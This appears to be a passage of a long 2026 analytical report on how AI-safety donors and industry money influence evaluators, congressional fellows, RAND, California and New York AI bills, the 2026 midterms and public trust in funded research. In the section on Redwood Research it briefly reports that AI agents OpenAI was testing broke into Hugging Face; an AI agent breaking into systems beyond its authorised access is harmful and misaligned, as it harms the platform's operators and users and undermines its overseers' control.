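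The loop works mostly through which groups get funded, so it could tilt the debate even if every group is sincere. It requires Anthropic's employees to give in broadly similar ways, and several thousand people might not. Still, Transformer reported that nearly 30 of them registered for a single effective altruism conference in early 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence group combined. Many of the new donors will probably take advice from the same few organisations.

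Sponsorship bias in drug trials is a reason to take the worry seriously. An Anthropic employee who pays for an evaluation of Claude is in much the same position as a drug company that pays for a trial. The comparison fits much less well when Good Ventures pays for research on chip exports, because the findings would affect the whole industry and Anthropic is only one firm in it.

Some people close to this funding, however, have criticised Anthropic harshly. Moskovitz told The New York Times that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing" and that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down. A donor who wanted grantees to protect the share price would be unlikely to say this publicly on the day of the listing. A grantee that criticises the company can now quote its main donor.

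The day before the listing, the Center for AI Safety published a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The centre counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. Open Philanthropy gave the centre over $9 million in general support in 2022 and 2023, and Tallinn's fund recommended about $1.1 million for the centre and its lobbying arm in 2025. Both sums came mainly from people who had invested in Anthropic's first round, but this did not stop the centre from criticising the company.

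The statement is an imperfect test. The Open Philanthropy grants were at least about three years old by then, so the centre may have had little to lose. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, has also advised xAI, one of Anthropic's competitors, for a token salary.

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, concluded in November 2026 that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR refuses money from AI companies and their executives, and in 2024 it received about $17 million through the Audacious Project, a group of donors brought together by the conference organiser TED. Its criticism is therefore good evidence that evaluators can be blunt about Anthropic, but readers can infer little from it about groups that take money from Anthropic's staff.

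METR also depends on Anthropic for permission to see internal data. In a related assessment, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Even an evaluator that refuses every donation could therefore have a reason to stay on good terms with the company it examines.

Individual researchers have been even harsher. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many colleagues consider Anthropic the company most likely "to get everyone killed". More than 100 protesters gathered outside its offices on the day of the listing, including Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic in September over safety. The safety movement as a whole therefore does not protect Anthropic. These examples are weaker evidence about grantees, because people who have resigned from a company or never applied for its employees' money can speak freely.

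The criticism came before most of Anthropic's new millionaires could sell their shares, so this evidence is about the effect of older money from Moskovitz and Tallinn. The new money may already influence nonprofits that hope to receive it. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* describes nonprofits preparing to expand because of it, and a director who plans to hire staff with an expected gift has a reason to avoid offending the donor.

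### Redwood Research and OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in two outside organisations to investigate. One was Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep control of AI systems that might work against their users. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving.

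The grant let OpenAI call on experts whose salaries it does not pay. But it came from a funder whose main donors had backed Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival. That backing is weak evidence that Redwood had a financial reason to make OpenAI look bad, because a frightening accident at one AI company can lead to stricter laws for all of them and lower Anthropic's value too. METR also investigated the break-in, and its different funding makes it a useful check on Redwood.

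Stan worries more broadly that scrutiny of AI companies now depends on their market value. Coefficient Giving's Alexander Berger projects that AI wealth will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, but only if both Anthropic and OpenAI go public. If he is right, the budget for investigating accidents will be largest when investors are most confident about AI and could shrink just after a disaster shakes that confidence.

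Redwood's inquiry can't show whether groups with Anthropic-linked funding go easier on Anthropic, because it concerned a different company. A better test would compare how groups with and without such funding treat both companies. In an invented example, groups with the funding publish 40 criticisms of OpenAI and 10 of Anthropic, a ratio of four to one, while similar groups without it publish 36 and 12, a ratio of three to one. At the second ratio, the funded groups would have published about 13 criticisms of Anthropic, only about three more than they did. Most of the imbalance would therefore come from something that affects both sets of groups, such as OpenAI having had the more alarming year.

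## How grants reach legislation

Grants can pay for the people who advise legislators, the research that officials use when they write rules, and the groups that draft bills. Companies and individuals, unlike charities, can also spend money to elect or defeat legislators. A donor's effect is easier to see in the choice of topic or the first draft than in the law that passes, because by then governors, companies and voters have also influenced it.

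### Fellows in Congress

The Horizon Institute for Public Service is a nonprofit that trains people with technical expertise and helps them find posts in government offices and think tanks. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), an interview with Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, describes how the program works. Fellows take about ten weeks of part-time training, mostly online. They then talk to possible hosts until they find a mutual match, and work there full time for a year or two. In 2023 Horizon paid most fellows $105,000 a year and recent graduates $70,000. A 1970 law allows nonprofits to pay such salaries, so the host office doesn't have to.

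Open Philanthropy started the fellowship in 2022 and set aside nearly $3 million for the first class. In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that three senators leading work on AI legislation for Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, each had a fellow working on AI or biosecurity. The House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee also had fellows. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had recently proposed licences for advanced AI, had a fellow straight from OpenAI. His spokesperson would not say whether the fellow was helping with the proposal.

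Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Politico that fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest. He described the fellowship programme as the AI industry "inserting its staffers into Congress". David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of who backed the fellows. He asked readers to imagine AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobby, supplying congressional offices with foreign policy experts through a foundation that looked independent.

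Stretton's description goes too far, because Open Philanthropy had ties to AI companies but was not one. Skaggs's objection is stronger, since it applies even to a funder with nothing to gain financially. A senator who asks a fellow whether licensing is a good idea should know that the people who pay the fellow's salary have views on it.

Zwetsloot replied that Horizon takes no policy positions, doesn't screen applicants for their beliefs about AI risk and doesn't send fellows to particular offices. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon refuses money from donors who seem to want specific policy outcomes. Open Philanthropy said it had played no active part in choosing, training or placing fellows, even while it was hosting the programme. But Politico found a document from August 2022 in which Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's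 interests in global catastrophic risks". In the same document, Open Philanthropy said the programme valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. The first class may therefore have leaned towards the funder's outlook, even if later ones didn't.

Zwetsloot also said that Open Philanthropy was meant to be one funder among several. Horizon had other funders, including the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund. But according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, Good Ventures gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023. That is more than four times the $2.66 million Horizon spent in its first year as an independent organisation.

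According to the Washington Examiner, Horizon has placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. This is good evidence that Horizon does not favour a party, but much weaker evidence that it is neutral between issues, because a fellow who thinks catastrophic risk deserves more attention than biased software could bring that view to an office of either party.

The clearest case of possible influence on a bill is the GAIN AI Act, which Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced in August 2025 to give American buyers priority over foreign ones for the best AI chips. Banks had hosted a Horizon fellow, and many effective altruists favour limits on chip exports to China. His office did not answer when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped with the bill. But Banks is a national security hawk, and hawks want the same limits, so he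 had his own reasons to write it. The newspaper also found Horizon fellows who had published essays against heavy AI regulation.

The fellowship's largest effect may come after it ends. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a recommendation written for donors, reports that Horizon has placed more than 50 fellows and that everyone who had finished was still in policy or public service. Many of them received job offers from their hosts. A funder that pays for two years of someone's work can therefore affect an office's staffing for ten, although the former fellow has no obligation to the funder by then.

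Nobody has measured how much Horizon's fellows have affected legislation. Offices that want an AI expert were probably planning AI bills anyway, so simply comparing them with other offices would exaggerate the effect. Horizon's matching process allows a better comparison, because some offices talk to fellows but don't get one. If offices that got fellows went from two AI bills a year to eight, while those that tried and failed went from two to six, the fellows could explain about two of the eight bills.

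### RAND and the 2023 executive order

Open Philanthropy gave the RAND Corporation $5.5 million in April 2023 for work on the risks of advanced AI, and $10 million in May for biosecurity. The grants were a small part of RAND's income, which is more than $300 million a year, but they were large for a young subject, and RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, could spend both as he saw fit.

That same April, Jeff Alstott, a senior scientist at RAND, sent members of the Omidyar Network a detailed plan to require licences for advanced AI. He wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties, that it was "not a RAND report", and that they should keep it off the public internet. RAND told Politico that Alstott had wanted privacy because the plan was unfinished, and that RAND's rules prevent any funder from influencing its analysis.

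The timing counts slightly against influence, even though it looks suspicious. A detailed plan that had gone to about 40 congressional staff by April 19 was probably under way before the April grant arrived. Open Philanthropy more likely chose to fund people who already agreed with it, though Alstott could have known that a grant was coming.

Critics also argued that licensing would protect OpenAI and Anthropic, to which Open Philanthropy had ties, because smaller rivals could not afford to comply. Open Philanthropy replied that the rules would burden only the companies building the most dangerous systems, and that these were also the richest. The critics may be right about the effect on smaller rivals, but Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark publicly opposed licensing in June 2023, which suggests that the proposal was not meant to benefit his company.

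On October 30, 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI. It gave federal agencies more than a hundred instructions, including to require companies to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and to share the results of safety tests. Shortly before the signing, Matheny told RAND staff that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action", according to the Washington Examiner. Politico reported in December that RAND had played a key role in drafting the order.

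The grants' contribution to that role is harder to judge. Matheny and Alstott had both worked in Biden's White House before joining RAND, so officials there would probably have listened to them without Open Philanthropy's funding. Matheny's remark is also a chief executive's account of his own organisation's success, and "informed" can mean anything from supplying a clause to confirming what officials had already decided. The grants very likely let RAND do more analysis and finish it sooner, which matters when a White House writes an order in a few months.

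Matheny was previously the founding director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which received $55 million from Open Philanthropy ahead of its 2019 launch and $42 million in 2021. Zwetsloot helped to launch the same centre before he started Horizon, and Matheny once sat on Horizon's advisory board. RAND, the Georgetown centre and Horizon therefore share a main funder in this field and several of the same people. An official who heard similar advice from RAND, the centre and a Horizon fellow should give their agreement less weight than agreement among unconnected organisations, as with the education witnesses who shared a funder.

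On December 14, 2023, six members of the House Science Committee, including its Republican chairman and senior Democrat, wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency setting up an AI Safety Institute. They complained that NIST planned to fund outside research for the institute without announcing a competition or explaining how it would choose recipients. They also called the AI safety field's findings "often self-referential". Press reports named RAND as a likely partner.

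The committee had a Horizon fellow on its staff that autumn, so the letter is a counterexample to the idea that placing a fellow captures an office. However, the letter objected to how NIST would choose whom to fund and did not accuse any donor of having dictated research.

On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. Expert advice can change an executive order quickly because few people have to agree, but the next president can revoke it just as quickly.

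### Three state bills

State legislators took up similar ideas. In California, an outside group can formally sponsor a bill, which means it brings the idea to a legislator, helps write the text and campaigns for it. New York has no equivalent role, so the groups behind its law are harder to identify.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | California | California | New York |
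| Lead legislators | Scott Wiener | Scott Wiener | Alex Bores, Andrew Gounardes |
| Groups | Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice, Economic Security California Action | Encode, Economic Security California Action, Secure AI Project | Encode, among other supporters |
| Main duty on developers | Take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, keep a way to shut models down | Publish safety plans, report serious incidents | Publish safety plans, report serious incidents |
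| Result | Vetoed, September 2024 | Signed, September 2025 | Signed, December 2025 |

The sponsors of SB 1047 had different backers. Open Philanthropy had given general support to the Center for AI Safety, the charity linked to the first sponsor. Economic Security California Action belongs to a network that Chris Hughes, another co-founder of Facebook, helped start as a campaign for guaranteed incomes. Encode Justice, later renamed Encode, began in 2020 as a student campaign against the use of risk-scoring algorithms in California's bail decisions. Its funders have included the Omidyar Network and the Future of Life Institute.

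This variety weakens the claim that a single donor was behind the bill. Encode is the most interesting case because it started with harms that AI was already causing and later worked on catastrophic risks as well. Its published grants don't show whether it changed its priorities because money was available for catastrophic risk or because ChatGPT changed its leaders' minds, as it did many other people's.

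The AI company Anthropic requested the most important changes to SB 1047. In July 2024 it wrote to Wiener that it would support the bill only if he amended it. It wanted the state to hold companies responsible for disasters instead of policing their precautions beforehand, and it opposed a new state agency for advanced models. In August, legislators dropped the agency, removed criminal penalties for false safety statements and limited the attorney general's power to sue before harm occurred. Anthropic then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

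The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm had sponsored the stricter text that Anthropic wanted to weaken. Moskovitz and Tallinn had invested in Anthropic, so one could see donors as influencing the bill through both the sponsor and the company, though the two disagreed about how strict it should be.

OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed even the weaker bill, as did several Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. Newsom vetoed it, arguing that it covered only the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones used in risky settings might be just as dangerous. That objection is serious, but a governor who only wanted to satisfy the industry could have given the same reason.

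Newsom then asked a group of academics to recommend an approach. One of its three leaders, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had opposed SB 1047 and ran a start-up backed by Andreessen Horowitz. In June 2025 the group nevertheless recommended that companies publish more about their safety practices, and that the state protect whistleblowers and collect incident reports. Wiener rewrote SB 53 around those ideas. Before the final vote, legislators removed a requirement for yearly outside audits. Anthropic endorsed the bill, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto.

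The RAISE Act became milder too. The version New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it only with changes that brought it closer to SB 53. These changes removed the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

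Funded groups had the most influence over what the legislatures discussed and the least over what the governors would sign. Without them, California might well have had no bill on catastrophic AI risk in early 2024. But Governor Newsom vetoed that bill, SB 1047, and the sponsors settled for a much weaker one a year later.

Even that conclusion doesn't exclude other causes. Wiener kept writing AI bills after his defeat, and Bores has a master's degree in computer science and once worked at the software company Palantir, so neither needed a donor to interest him in the subject. Many large AI companies had already promised governments that they would publish safety policies, which made a law requiring them easy to accept. The run of alarming incidents in 2026 can't explain the laws, because both governors had signed them before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that July.

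The credit a funder could claim for a law depends on how much the groups it funded raised the law's chance of passing. Suppose a law like SB 53 had a 50% chance of passing with the groups' work and a 30% chance without it. If the law passed, there is a 40% chance that it would have failed without the groups, since they supplied 20 of the 50 percentage points. Nobody knows the real probabilities, and a supporter and a critic of the groups could defend very different ones.

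Credit for a single law can also be counted more than once. If SB 53 needed Encode, the academics' report and Anthropic's endorsement to pass, then anyone who paid for any of the three can truthfully say that the law depended on them. Donors' annual reports and critics' exposés can both mistakenly treat one necessary contribution as the whole cause.

### Who paid for the 2026 campaigns

The laws' opponents could also try to unseat the legislators who wrote them. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, launched in August 2025 to support light regulation and a single national law that would override state ones. Industry super PACs aim to block state AI rules and punish lawmakers who push them, according to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026). The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave Leading the Future $25 million each, and OpenAI's president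 Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave another $25 million.

Its main rival is the Public First network, which wants stronger safeguards. Public First Action, a 501(c)(4), is at the network's centre. Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026) lists the group's priorities, including openness from AI companies, controls on chip exports and opposition to overriding state laws without a strong federal standard. The group works with one super PAC for Democrats and another for Republicans.

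Reports on this spending often combine sums that the law treats very differently.

| Money | Examples | May it support or oppose candidates? |
|---|---|---|
| Charitable grants | Good Ventures to Horizon, Open Philanthropy to RAND | No, by law |
| Company gifts | Anthropic's $40m to Public First Action | No, under Anthropic's own terms |
| Executives' and investors' money | $75m from Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans; $1m from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei | Yes |
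| Other individuals' money | Donations from AI researchers | Yes |

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million that AI companies, executives and investors gave to industry-affiliated super PACs and groups that can hide their donors. It correctly attributes the money to a few very rich people and companies. But its total combines money from Anthropic and OpenAI's president, although they funded opposite sides of the argument.

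Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. In its July announcement, Anthropic (2026) said that neither gift could be used to influence any candidate's election. Baeza Garcia (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* that Amodei's personal $1 million went to a super PAC, so that restriction did not apply to it.

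The company's restriction on its money has some effect, but less than it appears to. Suppose a group has $60 million and plans to split it equally between public education and elections. If a company gives it $40 million for education only, the group can use the gift for all of its planned education work and move the $30 million it had set aside for education to elections. It would then spend $60 million of its own money on elections while still complying with the restriction. Earmarks at the World Health Organization can have the same weakness.

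Lawyers commonly interpret US law as limiting a 501(c)(4)'s election work to less than half of its spending. Each extra dollar given for education therefore lets the group spend nearly another dollar on elections, if other donors provide it. No public evidence shows that Public First Action planned its budget this way.

Public First Action certainly had donors other than Anthropic. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported the total at the end of June, when Anthropic had given only its first $20 million. The other three-quarters came from people or organisations that Public First Action does not have to name. Calling the network "Anthropic-funded" is accurate but leaves out most of its funding.

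AI safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on candidates of both parties by mid-October, according to *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026). Some of the donors work at AI companies or safety nonprofits. Jacob Eliosoff, a cryptocurrency investor active in New York's effective altruism community, said he began giving because he feared that Leading the Future would frighten politicians into silence.

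Another safety group, Guardrails Alliance, had raised $11.7 million between its super PAC and its 501(c)(4). AI workers and unions of teachers and professors fund the group, which aims to make the AI industry's money a liability for any politician who accepts it.

By election day, the safety side had spent considerably more than the industry. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) counts $44.4 million from super PACs that favour regulation and $27.9 million from those that oppose it, using federal records compiled by Transformer. Curi's older figure for the safety side is higher, at $48 million, probably because it includes donations that individuals made directly. The writer Molly White's tracker puts the two sides' combined spending at $79 million across 68 seats, compared with Gage's $72.3 million.

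Leading the Future used far less than the roughly $100 million it reportedly launched with, though much of that may have been promises. It finished with just over $20 million. Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million, partly because of a revolt by OpenAI's staff. Donors can therefore face pressure from employees as well as outside critics.

### The race against Alex Bores

The most expensive contest was the June Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan, where Bores, the co-author of the RAISE Act, ran. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports a slightly lower combined total of $21.3 million, or 42% of the two networks' primary spending.

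Bores came second, which shows that outspending an opponent almost two to one doesn't guarantee a win, but it isn't clear that Leading the Future's money beat him. The winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, so the result doesn't suggest that voters were rejecting regulation.

Leading the Future's main audience, however, may have been other politicians. The United States has more than 7,000 state legislators, and any of them could see that a politician who wrote a modest AI law had faced $8 million in hostile spending. If even a few decided to leave AI alone as a result, the campaign would have affected legislation in states where the network never bought an advertisement. This effect is hard to measure because nobody can count the bills that legislators decided not to write.

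Safety groups used the same tactic. In October, Guardrails' advocacy arm warned candidates of "active, mobilized opposition" if they did not commit to safety regulation (Gold, 2026, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*). A legislator who supports a safety bill after such a warning may believe in it or be avoiding an attack. Voters can't tell which, and safety donors make the same complaint about the industry.

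### What the money won in November

The win rates that political groups advertise mean little if the groups mostly back safe incumbents. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows this with Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC that the AI networks modelled themselves on. Fairshake claimed a success rate of about 92%. White found that it had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

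Leading the Future also spent most of its general election money on safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Candidates backed by the network also lost competitive House races in Montana and North Carolina.

Democrats had their best election in decades and gained more than 40 House seats, so the results don't by themselves show that voters punished candidates for taking the industry's money. The table shows the November results of the candidates Gage names, by party and supporter. Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative group on the industry side.

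| Supported by | Democrats who won | Republicans who won |
|---|---|---|
| Public First network | 4 of 4 | 1 of 5 |
| Leading the Future or Alliance for a Better Future | 1 of 1 | 0 of 6 |

A guess that every Democrat would win and every Republican would lose would have been right for 15 of the 16 candidates, compared with 11 for a guess that the safety side would always win. In one Florida district the two networks backed opposing candidates, and Jared Moskowitz, the Democrat backed by the industry, beat Scott Singer, the Republican backed by the safety side. The list is short and leaves out many safe seats, but nothing in it suggests that either network's money mattered more than party.

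Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, was one of the four winning Democrats and took Pelosi's old seat in San Francisco. His victory puts someone with experience writing AI laws in Congress, but it is no evidence of a national swing towards AI regulation, because no Republican could realistically have won that seat.

All eleven targets of Guardrails Alliance and a similar group, Tomorrow Together, lost, but they might have lost without the groups' opposition. Both groups opposed Jon Husted, the Republican senator from Ohio, so the eleven targets were ten different people, nine of them Republicans. If each of the nine had a 90% chance of losing in such a bad year for the party, all of them would lose about 39% of the time, even if the results were independent. The groups may also have picked candidates who were already in trouble.

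The tenth was Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles. His defeat is the best evidence that Guardrails' spending changed a result, because the national swing can't explain it. Still, it is one race, and an incumbent can lose for many local reasons.

Voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, and in one poll 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, acknowledge that larger shares cited other issues, such as corruption, the cost of living and the war with Iran. Their caution is persuasive because their publisher, the Center for AI Safety, would benefit from claiming a victory. Opponents of data centres also have mostly local concerns, which differ from the risks safety donors had spent years warning about. In a Gallup poll cited by the Campaign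 Legal Center, 70% of Americans opposed having a data centre built in their area, mainly because of the environment and their quality of life.

The election may still change AI law through what politicians believe about why the Republican lost. Shaunna Thomas, who runs Guardrails Alliance, told Curi before the vote that the test was whether industry-backed candidates would lose and whether people would see the money as a central reason. A senator who thinks AI money made the Republican lose in South Carolina will be less afraid of Leading the Future, even if the Republican would have lost anyway.

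Hashim (2026) similarly argues in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI did not decide most votes, but that members of Congress will now fear the industry's super PACs less. He expects Congress to pass a stronger bill than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, in early 2027, possibly requiring tests and government approval for the most powerful models. Trump would still have to sign it.

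If Congress passes such a law, its supporters and opponents will both be tempted to credit the safety donors. Comparing the law with the FRONTIER Act would partly test that claim. The bill predates the election, so the election result cannot explain any clause that was already in it. A stricter clause that first appears in 2027 could be partly due to the campaign spending, but also to the new Democratic majority or the incidents of 2026.

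## How funding ties affect public trust

Accusations that donors bought AI safety advocacy can weaken that advocacy even if the money had no influence on it, as long as audiences care who paid. The most careful experiments on how much people care about funding sources studied doctors reading about drug trials.

### How doctors react to a sponsor's name

In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues sent American internists summaries of trials of three imaginary drugs, and 269 internists took part. The researchers randomly assigned each trial high, medium or low rigour by varying features such as sample size, blinding and dropout rates. They also randomly named the funder as a drug company or the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, or named no funder.

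Doctors who read that a company had funded a drug's trial were less willing to prescribe the drug than those who read nothing about funding (odds ratio 0.68). They also had less confidence in the results (0.71) and rated the same methods as less rigorous (0.63). The difference in willingness to prescribe was larger between company-funded and NIH-funded trials (0.52). At that ratio, if half of the doctors would prescribe a drug after reading an NIH-funded trial, about a third would after reading an identical company-funded trial.

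The doctors marked down strong trials as well as weak ones, which worried Kesselheim and colleagues. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Clinical Research* (2012) quotes their view that a trial's rigour, "not its funding disclosure, should be a primary determinant of its credibility". But the doctors came fairly close to that standard. High rather than medium rigour tripled the odds that they would prescribe a drug, while naming a company as the funder lowered the odds about as much as low rather than medium rigour did. Some distrust of company trials was also reasonable, because ordinary quality checks miss much of the bias in them. An editorial in the same journal criticised the doctors' attitude, but NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors, replied that past events had given them good reason for it.

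A bigger weakness of the experiment is that the doctors may have felt obliged to react to the funder's name. NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012) notes that they knew the trials were invented and that the study was about funding, so they would have looked for the name.

In two later experiments, researchers hid the purpose from participants. Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014), in *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, showed each participating French family doctor a summary of one of 75 real company trials with favourable conclusions, with or without the funder's name. Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, gave Dutch psychiatrists a summary of a trial of an invented antipsychotic.

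| Experiment | Readers | Did they know it was about funding? | Effect of naming a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kesselheim and colleagues | 269 American internists | Yes | Odds ratio of 0.71 for confidence in the results |
| Buffel du Vaure and colleagues | 354 French family doctors | No | Confidence 0.2 points higher out of 10, with a margin from 0.6 lower to 1.0 higher |
| Tijdink and colleagues | 395 Dutch psychiatrists | No | Credibility 0.12 points lower on a 10-point scale, not significant |

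These results conflict less than they seem to. An odds ratio of 0.71 corresponds to a drop of roughly a fifth of a standard deviation, but the French experiment was large enough to detect only a drop of half a standard deviation or more. The smaller drop is within the margin of error of both later experiments. Together, the three results suggest that naming a sponsor slightly reduces a study's credibility, and perhaps hardly at all when readers aren't thinking about money.

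People who believe that money distorts research may not apply that belief when they judge a particular study. On average, the Dutch psychiatrists scored 8 out of 10 for agreement that a drug company can influence a study's results, but those who agreed most strongly did not judge the company-funded trial more harshly. They did rate the trial 0.81 points less credible when the new drug beat the old one.

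### Which funders people discount

A funder's name probably matters most when people think the funder stands to gain. In an Australian experiment, the psychologist Christine Critchley (2008) found that people trusted stem cell researchers at a private company less than those at a university, largely because people expected the company's scientists to care less about benefiting the public. Naming a funder can also increase trust. In Kesselheim's experiment, doctors had more confidence in NIH-funded trials than in trials that named no funder.

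Travis Ridout, Michael Franz and Erika Franklin Fowler (2015) found that an attack advertisement persuaded people more when it came from an unknown group than from a candidate, but that naming the group's donors removed this advantage. "Public First" and "Leading the Future" are similarly unfamiliar names, and few viewers could guess who funds either group.

It is hard to predict from this how people would react to an AI safety philanthropist, because their reaction would depend on how the donor is described. Dustin Moskovitz would sound a little like the NIH if described as a philanthropist, and more like a drug company if described as an early investor in Anthropic. Party loyalty could matter too, since Republicans may react differently to him after learning that he supports Democrats.

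An inexpensive experiment could settle much of this. Researchers could show people the same argument for outside audits of AI companies and vary only the funder named, for example none, Moskovitz, Anthropic or Andreessen Horowitz. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one Kesselheim found among doctors, they would need about 440 people for each version. A typical national poll of 2,000 people would be large enough to test all four.

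### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In November 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, claimed that donors had manufactured the public's distrust of AI. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that Sacks, relying on Nirit Weiss-Blatt's research into the field's donors, blamed a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex". As evidence that "propaganda money" had worked, Sacks cited polling in which 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States.

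Those figures don't support the charge. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*, which published the same two numbers, puts Canada at 40% and the Netherlands at 36%, and a campaign aimed at Washington can't easily explain either. The American figure had also risen four points since 2022, while AI safety donors were spending heavily.

Public fear of AI also predates most of the philanthropic funding. Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) reports a poll from May of that year. Coefficient Giving's AI grants through 2023 totaled less than it gave in 2025 alone. Advocates may still have contributed to the fear, since the Future of Life Institute had published a famous open letter calling for a pause in AI development two months before the poll. But ChatGPT had been out for six months by then, and many people had formed an opinion by using it.

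Open Philanthropy answered that it supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" to manage AI's risks and realise its benefits. A defender of effective altruism told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which the donors don't talk about. That argument was stronger in 2025 than it is now, because recent polls also find widespread fear for human survival. Sacks, a venture capitalist with close links to Silicon Valley, also had ties that a reader might want to check.

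### OpenAI's subpoenas

In 2025, while defending itself against a lawsuit by Elon Musk, one of its co-founders, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticised it, partly to find out who was funding them and whether Musk was involved. They included Encode, which was then sponsoring California's SB 53, and the Midas Project, a small watchdog group.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the question about Musk's funding by pointing out that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side in the case, which is a fair reason to ask. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said that Musk had no part in funding the group, and objected that the subpoena also demanded private messages about SB 53. A company that only wants to identify a group's donors has much less need for those messages.

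Such a demand can hurt a small group whatever the answer is. A few weeks of legal work matter little to a company of OpenAI's size, but could take up most of the time of a nonprofit with a handful of staff. Other groups may also decide that criticising the company isn't worth the trouble, an effect that public opinion polls wouldn't measure.

### The attacks of September 2026

The next round of attacks followed unusually prominent warnings. In September 2026 a researcher resigned from Anthropic and accused the company of "gambling with our lives". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called on American AI companies to cooperate in slowing down, and Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the idea. President Trump rejected an international slowdown.

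Trump's officials have attacked effective altruism. The Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", according to *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026). Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, accused the movement of "sanctimonious rhetoric" meant to force the military into submission, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research, called its ideology "dangerous". The movement is an easy partisan target because about 70% of respondents to its 2024 survey leaned left.

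The officials mostly attacked the movement's beliefs, while sympathetic writers focused on its funding. In *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, an investigation for the conservative Washington Examiner, Crozier (2026) reported that allies of Anthropic back organisations that warn about AI. This accurately describes some funding ties, such as those of Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, but it explains the warnings much less well, since several were aimed at Anthropic itself.

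In *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), the Foundation for Freedom Online compared AI safety experts to people who had fought online disinformation, whom it regards as censors. It objected to METR partly because METR's head has supported open borders and partly because METR works with RAND, which gets more than half of its money from the federal government. Neither point bears on whether METR's measurements are right. METR also takes no money from AI companies, so it is an odd example to use in criticizing captured experts.

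### Who pays the critics

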